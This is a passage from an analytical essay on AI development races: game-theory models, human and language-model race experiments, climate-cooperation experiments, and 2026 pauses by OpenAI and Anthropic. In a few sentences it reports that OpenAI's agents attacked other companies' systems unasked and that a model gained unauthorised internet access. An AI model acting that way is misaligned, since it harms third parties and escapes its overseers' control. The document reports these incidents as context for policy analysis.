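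*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which developers who learn their rivals' capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they find they are close. The leading AI companies seem to be close, so publishing their exact positions could be risky in a race without an agreement.

These results are a weaker objection to verifying a slowdown. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can use what it learns to punish a rival for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness is useful because it makes that punishment possible. A sensible compromise might be for inspectors to report whether each developer kept to the limit, without publishing how close it was to its rivals.

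Tan predicts that verification would calm a race early on but lead to a sprint at the end. An example based on his payoffs shows why. Suppose AGI is worth 40 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each side 200. A state that deploys expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18. Waiting while its rival deploys gives it −40, so a state that expects its rival to deploy if it waits is in Tan's "suicide region" and deploys anyway.

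If inspectors show that the rival can't deploy for years, the state loses nothing by waiting and can work on safety until deployment is worthwhile. But accurate information can also set off a sprint to deploy. If the state that is behind learns that the leader is nearly ready, it again faces a loss of 40, and with these numbers it would rather deploy first as long as its own system has more than about a 71% chance of being safe.

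Tan proposes pairing verification with prize-sharing. If the loser were sure to get 40% of the value, a state would get −30.8 from deploying first and −27.2 from letting its rival go first, so neither state would have a reason to sprint.

A final sprint to deployment seems less likely under an agreement that keeps every developer well below that point, because inspectors would report a breach before anyone was ready to deploy. The danger would come when the limit was about to expire, so the agreement would have to settle in advance who could deploy first and what the others would receive.

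### What the first cheat gains

No inspection system is perfect, so Aarne and Petrie also ask which kind of agreement would give the first state to break it the smallest advantage. They consider two states that have an agreement worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth U, while losing it is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the first cheat's chance of winning if it doesn't, cheating doesn't pay as long as

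U × (1 − d) × w < 1

If the other state detects cheating immediately, neither has a head start and w is about one half. Slower detection raises w. With U = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement holds as long as w is below 74%, so inspectors can take some time to detect cheating. With U = 2, w has to stay below 56%, so they have to detect it almost immediately. If a state valued winning at five times the agreement, even immediate detection would preserve the agreement only if the chance of catastrophe were above 60%.

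Aarne and Petrie consider a U of 1.5 reasonable, but note that a state that simply wanted as many resources as possible might put it between 2 and 10. They also treat a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race, which may overstate the appeal of cheating.

Aarne and Petrie then compare two ways of using the devices on the chips. Under one agreement, the devices only report what the chips are doing, while under the other they block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie think reporting would probably make the agreement more stable. If one state breaks a reporting agreement, the other can start racing as soon as it finds out. But if one state secretly learns to disable the blocks, its rival's chips remain locked, and the rival may need a long time to free them. The cheating state might even be able to keep them locked by refusing to approve a necessary software update.

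Reporting would fail if a state could win, or do catastrophic damage, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie did not find this very plausible in 2025, because if reports were nearly instant, the state might have only a few hours to do so. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly have more reason to prefer blocking.

A reporting agreement also leaves both sides with huge numbers of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could set off the sudden race that "mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to prevent. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, that danger raises d, which makes each state less willing to break the agreement.

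## Experiments with people and with language models

The calculations so far assume that a developer works out which choice benefits it most and makes it. People don't always do that, and nobody can rerun the real race under different conditions. Researchers have therefore built small games with similar incentives and watched people, and more recently language models, play them.

### A race for two pounds

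For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each person ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points, with more for unsafe development.

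Unsafe choices also built up a risk of losing everything the player had earned in the race, which applied only if the player won or tied. For a player who always acted unsafely, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. It was half as large for a player who acted unsafely half the time.

If each player picks one kind of development and sticks to it, the expected payoffs in points are:

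| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 |

The 10% version is therefore a deadlock, and the other two are stag hunts. But the players could change their choice in any round. Against a rival who always acted safely, one unsafe round was enough to win, and in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, it carried a risk of less than 7%. That made it worth about 103 points, far more than the 59 from a tie. The rival could draw level again only by responding with an unsafe round.

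After the first round, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in each of the others. Before the experiment, Domingos and Han had publicly registered a prediction that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, although two players who always act unsafely can expect 27 points each at 60% and only 7 at 90%. They also measured each person's appetite for risk beforehand, using a choice between six bets, but it did not predict how that person would play.

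The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. We would expect this pattern if developers race because others do. But Domingos and Han looked for it only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect.

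The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just acted safely, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just acted unsafely, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so we can't tell how careful the same people would have been without one.

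The biggest difference from the AI race is that the risk was private. An unsafe player endangered only their own winnings, and a player who lost the race kept the few points they had. In the argument about AI, a developer that stops can still die in its rival's accident. Sharing the risk could change people's behaviour in either direction. Players would have less reason to be careful against a reckless rival, because the rival's unsafe choices would endanger them anyway. But some people who will gamble with their own £2 might hesitate to gamble with someone else's. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, so it is poor evidence about the first premise, the shared disaster, and better evidence about how quickly players stop being cautious once one of them does.

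### The same race between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The other five came from OpenAI's and Google's smaller, cheaper ranges, so the paper is somewhat inaccurate in calling all seven frontier models.

Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. They also responded very differently to the level of risk:

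| Share of unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, acting unsafely in almost every decision at the lowest level (10%) and in almost none at the highest (90%). This is the best policy for two players who are sure to make the same choice, because joint unsafe development has a slightly higher payoff than joint safety at 10% and a much lower one at 90%. People, who could not be sure the other player would choose as they did, behaved much the same at 60% and 90%.

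People also differed from one another much more than copies of one model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the people but usually played in ways that fit none of the patterns, so a model with a humanlike average is not a substitute for a human sample.

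A single instruction could change a model's behaviour more than the risk did. The researchers told the models how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Changing this description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 82 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and by 98 for GPT-5.4-nano. If a company asked such a model how fast to go, the wording of the request might determine the advice.

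The models may also not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. A model like that can produce a plausible sequence of moves without taking the risk into account at all.

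The researchers extended the game to three, four and five players, but only for the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely in 16% of its choices with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% made little consistent difference to either. The theoretical models of Gan and of the Chicago researchers predict that competitors hurry more when there are more of them, but this experiment can't test that because it had only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. In addition, the danger still fell only on the winner, so a fifth reckless player did not make the race more dangerous for the other four.

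### Language models in one-off dilemmas

The scenarios in *GT-HarmBench* describe dangers to others as well as to the player. *GT-HarmBench* used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 short stories from an MIT database of more than 1,600 AI risks, each story with the payoffs of a classic game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast pushed ahead with the weapons.

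Fifteen models each chose once for both sides of every story. The table gives the share of choices that led to the best total outcome for the two sides, for six of the models, and the average for all fifteen.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% |
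| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

On average, the models were most restrained in chicken, as the theory predicts, since a collision there is the worst outcome for both players. Unexpectedly, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated less often in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player would never cooperate. One possible reason is that in these stag hunts, the option that protects a player if the other doesn't cooperate also sounds cautious, so a model trained to be careful may choose it and miss the better joint outcome.

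The models responded strongly to the story as well as to the payoffs. When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models defected 91% of the time on average. Adding the numbers to the story also made several models more selfish. This makes it hard to predict what a model would do in a real negotiation, where an official could describe the same choice as a threat to humanity or as a table of national gains.

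The researchers also added an institution to the story for six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while a binding contract raised it by only 3. In chicken, the kind of assurance that helps in a stag hunt makes racing look safe to the other player. With contracts, the models often drove straight on once they read that the other side would swerve, and collisions rose from 6% of cases to 38%. Non-binding messages raised collisions to 26%.

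These mediators and contracts existed only as sentences in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a real mediator could get the United States and China to agree. The models also had nothing at stake, and newer versions have replaced several of them. The results would matter most if officials or executives asked such systems for advice. They are very little evidence of how the companies that made the models would behave, and Claude's restraint doesn't imply that Anthropic would stop.

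### A catastrophe that strikes everyone

Experiments on climate change come closer to the first premise, because the whole group suffers if it does too little. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each of six students €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the experiment.

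Of the ten groups that faced a 90% risk, five reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. One group in ten succeeded when the risk was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

The failures at the lower risks are easy to explain. A student who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each student can expect to keep €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So at 50% the group gains nothing on average by reaching the target, and at 10% it loses. Students in these groups are like developers who think the danger is small and have no reason to want a joint stop. The 90% risk is the real test of cooperation. Half the groups failed it, even though every member would have been five times better off on average if all had paid their share than if nobody had paid.

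Real climate talks are far more complicated, but Milinski is convinced that the game represents the basic interaction correctly, according to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences*. The game is less like AI development, because the students shared the danger but weren't racing. A student who held back money saved at most €40 and didn't take anyone's customers or gain power over the others. Domingos and Han's players did race for a prize, but they shared no danger. Players would probably cooperate less in a game with both a prize and a shared danger than in Milinski's, because they would gain more by holding out.

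### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to buy up to twenty poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, but neither was binding.

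When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, no group avoided the loss. Another ten groups, who knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss, also failed to avoid it.

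With a known threshold, 98% of the students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and both failures occurred because one person bought far fewer than promised. With an unknown threshold, students pledged slightly more on average, about 16 chips each, but bought only about 8. Many used their pledges to get others to contribute.

The results differed because of what one more chip was worth to the person who bought it. The group didn't have much less to gain when the threshold was unknown. With a known threshold of 150, each student ended up with €32.50 if all bought their share, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. With the unknown threshold, buying all 200 chips would have left each student with €30 for certain.

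Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the others have bought 135. A student who buys 15 spends €6 and avoids a loss of €15. If that student buys 14, the whole group fails, so everyone has a reason to keep their promise as long as the others do. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the group has already bought more than 100 chips. One more chip costs €1 and reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays each student. The chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, so they would all be better off if everyone kept buying, but each does better by not buying, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt.

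In a later experiment, which Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range. The same calculation gives the value of an extra chip within each range:

| Where the threshold could be | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
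| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 |

Groups began to succeed at the point where the extra chip became worth more than it cost. So the students were responding to their incentives, not simply confused by uncertainty. People have little incentive to contribute unless they can each see that their own contribution might decide the outcome.

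AI developers are in the position of the students who failed. They don't know at what level of capability they might lose control of a system, so each new model adds a little to the risk instead of clearly crossing a line. Fudenberg and Koh's hazard rate represents the danger in the same way. A developer that delays one model bears the whole loss, while all the others share the benefit of the slightly lower risk. Unlike the students, developers also don't know the odds. Experiments have given mixed results on whether this makes matters worse. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some in which groups did better when they knew the probabilities of the possible thresholds and others that found no clear difference.

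The students cooperated well even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. This suggests that developers could cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a disaster would be, as long as they agreed on what would trigger it. But even the smallest possible loss in the experiment was worth avoiding. A developer who doubts there is any serious danger is more like Milinski's students who faced a 10% risk.

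Better tests of AI systems might help by showing where the danger begins. Hurlstone and colleagues tested a similar idea with 240 people in Australia, who played a version of Milinski's game in groups of six. At first the players knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and even then it did not reliably prevent the catastrophe. Safety tests for AI are far less precise, as Anthropic's trouble with its own ambiguous thresholds shows.

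Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of a catastrophe is not enough and that a treaty has to change what countries gain by staying out. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and whose members restricted trade with countries that had not joined. A country that expected the others to join therefore had good reason to join too. The countries that make advanced AI chips could likewise sell them only to members of an agreement. The United States already refuses to sell China the best chips, so the agreement would have to offer China access to them as well as threaten to withhold chips if it stayed out.

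## What companies did when one of them slowed down

The players in these experiments risked only a few pounds or euros. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their most advanced models while their rivals were free to continue. According to the commitment-problem argument, no developer can risk doing this.

But a pause doesn't refute the argument by itself. A company may stop because its own laboratory isn't safe to work in, and it would then stop even if it had no rivals. It may also stop so briefly that it loses almost nothing. A real counterexample would be a developer that gave up ground it could have kept, without knowing whether anyone would follow. These were the main pauses:

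| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | A security incident and a more capable model |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No restart date given at the time | The same |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access |
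| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

### OpenAI in August and September

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems without being asked to. Early evidence also suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.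 The company also shifted resources towards safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

OpenAI had selfish reasons to pause. When a company's agents break into other people's systems, the company risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, whether or not it is winning the race. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In Conitzer's game, a developer abstains whatever the other developer does if its own project would do it more harm than good. A pause to fix a company's own containment failures fits that case, so we can learn little from it about what a developer would lose by stopping first when the danger is shared.

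The hold on the largest training run is better evidence. OpenAI said it wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead, which is a broader aim than fixing the fault behind the incident. But it continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the hold, and had launched Astra by 11 September.

OpenAI announced its two-week training pause only after it had ended, so the news could hardly have led rivals to join it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that OpenAI had resumed the paused training under tighter controls by 18 August, though much of the work on Astra remained suspended.

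The September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not report the restart until 23 October. If a rival had also paused and waited for that report, it would have restarted three weeks after OpenAI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can never restart, so they only need to find out that a rival has stopped. Real developers can restart, so they also need to find out quickly when a rival's pause has ended.

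Outsiders could check little of this for themselves. On 22 October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Checking that a company has stopped training would be a different task, but it would need similar access.

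OpenAI also tied both pauses to the state of its own safeguards. It never said it would stay paused if others paused, or resume if they didn't. Its rivals therefore had no strategic reason to join, since their choice would not change how long OpenAI stayed paused. A pause can influence rivals in the way the models describe only if its length depends on what they do.

Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in August too. It had already disclosed incidents of its own in July, so we can't infer that it was following OpenAI. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that withholds a finished model gives up sales, but it doesn't necessarily slow frontier AI development, because its researchers may still be able to use it to help build the next one.

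### Calls for everyone to slow down

The July incidents also led employees of AI companies to organise. By 18 August, more than 1,000 people in the industry had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for a coordinated slowdown, and the number later passed 1,200.

The petition is relevant to the risk that a company that stops first will lose its researchers. If many researchers at every leading company want a slower pace, fewer will leave a company that slows down, and some may leave one that doesn't. By September, OpenAI was dealing with resignations and public warnings from former researchers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes these as part of the background to a staff meeting where Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers.

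The next day, Amodei used the petition's phrase as the title of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the July incident, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

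His plan has three steps, and each needs agreement from more parties than the one before. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes this access as permanent.

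A company can let evaluators in without slowing its training, so it loses little by doing so before its rivals. Giving them access also makes the company's later promises easier to check. This is a sensible first move for a developer that accepts the argument's fifth premise, that nobody can see soon enough whether rivals have stopped. But it doesn't test whether a developer can slow down without falling too far behind.

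Altman supported the call. He said that shifting attention to safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). OpenAI then matched the commitment to admit evaluators. Musk and Hassabis also backed Amodei, though a public endorsement requires no sacrifice. Mark Zuckerberg's main contribution was the accord that six companies signed at the White House later that month.

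The clearest case of one company matching another's commitment concerned access for evaluators, but both companies may have delivered less than they promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the commitments excellent but says that the evaluators haven't received the full access that an employee has, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in arms control.

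The immediate cause of OpenAI's September pause was a model's access to the internet, and the company had already paused once in August for similar reasons. The September pause began eight days after Amodei's essay, so the timing alone could make it look like a reply.

It is harder to tell whether rivals slowed down without announcing it. Siddiqui described rapid releases across the industry at the time, but these mostly reflect decisions companies made before anyone paused, because a model released in September had finished most of its training earlier. A slowdown in training that autumn would show up in models released months later, when it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary technical delays.

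### Anthropic's six weeks

In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. This is the strongest evidence against the argument, because no incident forced the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's explanation. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy) and better alignment.

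Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. He adds that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Anthropic's delay was only partial. The company kept selling its existing models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also continued smaller research projects, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If those projects produce better algorithms, the next model may arrive less than six weeks late, or arrive late but stronger.

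Outsiders also have trouble judging how long the delay was. An evaluator in the building can see a company switch off a training run, but postponing a run only changes a plan that few outsiders have seen. If chip shortages or engineering problems had pushed a run back to January, the company could still present the delay as a safety measure. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but to rule it out, an evaluator would have to read the company's schedules and messages from before the announcement.

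Anthropic made other changes that are easier to check. Mynavi News reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, mainly from the teams that make models more capable. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, thought these moves made the announcement more than a delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also began to require restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said it had fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

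Moving researchers to safety work is a bigger sacrifice for a company that intends to race than for one that intends to be careful, because the careful company wanted that work done anyway. So the staff moves are a better signal, in Kydd's sense, than the delay. But they are easy to reverse, since Anthropic could send the researchers back to their old teams within days.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Researchers can still use it for safety and security work if they have found it safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of about 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study a new model before developers use it to build its successor.

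The wait matters more as development gets faster. If a new generation takes six months to build and developers need the previous one to build it, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to the time and a 90-day wait adds about 50%. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same waits would add 47% and 300%. However fast building became, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to about 26. So Anthropic's own 14-day rule hardly slows development now and would still permit very fast self-improvement. Either wait also slows development less if researchers can make nearly as much progress with the previous model.

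In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that AI could be built safely. The first of his three reasons would no longer apply if everyone stopped, but the other two would. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Until he does, it is unclear whether the argument's second premise, that each developer would rather all stopped than all continued, holds for Anthropic, the company that has slowed down most deliberately.

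### What the pauses cost

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The statement doesn't quantify the harm or say which customers or researchers the company lost. Altman and Brockman also have a reason to emphasise the harm, because they use it to argue for standards that would bind their rivals too.

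The August measures were also expensive. OpenAI said its stricter security standards had required a lot of engineering and caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI will keep paying for this after any pause ends, and a rival that monitors its models less carefully doesn't have that expense.

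Customers do not seem to have left OpenAI after the August pause. By 11 September, demand for Astra had strained the company's computing capacity so much that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing capacity loses less by pausing, because it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers. It would still fall behind in research, and customers would notice only when rivals released better models.

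Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a short delay should cost. If one of his three level developers falls behind by the times below and the others continue as before, his formula gives:

| Delay | Chance of winning the prize | Loss of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 0% |
| 11 days | 32.7% | 0.9% |
| Six weeks | 31.0% | 3.5% |
| Six months | 24.0% | 14% |
| One year | 16.7% | 25% |

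These figures leave out catastrophe and discounting, and they depend on the value Gan assumed for a head start. Even so, a six-week delay reduces the developer's payoff by only about 3.5%. If a developer thought the chance of avoiding a catastrophe was 80%, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised that chance to about 83%. But a developer responsible for only part of the danger may not be able to raise the overall chance that much by working on its own safeguards.

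So the third premise was always a weak reason not to pause for a few days or weeks, and companies that take such pauses don't refute it. It is about a developer that stops and then has to wait for rivals that may never follow, which neither company has come close to trying.

The pauses may also have benefits that the models leave out. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he claims that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in it. He is describing his own company's success, and he gives no figures. But if he is right, caution attracts some researchers and puts pressure on rivals, so a company that slows down recovers part of what it loses.

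Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on 30 November after readers noticed a passage in Amodei's announcement of a delay at Anthropic. He said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own where it could, and that Claude had made this faster. Investors did not treat the announcement as a sign of weakness. Some of the companies that lost value that day made products Anthropic might no longer need.

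### What the companies asked governments to do

Both companies used the 30 November announcements to ask for rules that would cover every developer. Amodei says Anthropic's measures show that it believes in the principles he wants in law. He would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and could block those that posed unacceptable risks. The law would also require evaluators inside companies and the wait of 60 to 90 days. Officials could halt training if a company's safeguards were inadequate for its model's capabilities.

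Altman and Brockman want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve. They also want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They say they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies meet comparable standards, a complaint that closely matches the fifth premise.

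To set the thresholds, they suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log of the probability given to each word that came next)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so a lower score means a better model. OpenAI considers its perplexity figures competitively sensitive, but it decided to publish its progress on them to help create a shared measure.

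Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could help rivals see whether a company's pretraining has slowed down, but only if every company used the same text and divided it into words the same way, and outsiders could check the scores. It would probably reveal much less about reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to complete tasks and may not improve its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI's two pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, so they might not have shown up in any perplexity scores it published.

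These proposals support the view that the pauses are partly signals to governments. The companies may still be sincere, because a developer that feared a shared disaster and couldn't stop its rivals would send the same signal. But a cynical developer might send it too. Suppose a law that burdened its rivals would raise a company's value by 40%, and a six-week delay made that law 10 percentage points more likely. The delay would be worth 4% of the company's value and cost about 3.5%, so the company would delay even if it thought there was no danger. A six-month delay would cost about 14%, so a cynical company wouldn't delay that long for the same increase in the law's likelihood.

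Established companies may or may not benefit from these laws, depending on the details. A large company can spread the cost of evaluators and audits over more customers than a small one can. Amodei's rules would cover companies with models at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would escape them at first, but it would have to pay for compliance just as it was about to challenge the leaders. OpenAI would also benefit if governments adopted a measure that it had chosen and already knew how to score well on.

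A capability threshold can hurt the leader, however. Suppose developer A reaches a threshold in January, developer B will reach it in May, and each then needs six months to show that its safeguards are adequate. A can continue in July and B in November, so A keeps its four-month lead. But if A publishes its methods in July and B can use them, B can continue soon afterwards and A loses most of its lead. Amodei wants companies to publish safety techniques so that others can adopt them. A leader that does this under a system of thresholds gives up much of its advantage over its nearest rivals, though all of them may still be better protected against newcomers.

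Amodei's position on other laws is also hard to explain as self-protection. He thinks a federal law should leave states free to impose stricter rules in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm caused by its carelessness. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz is sceptical of much of the essay but strongly agrees with Amodei about this. He worries that a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy the letter of the law on the required risk reports without making its models safer, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do so too if they wanted.

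### The White House accord

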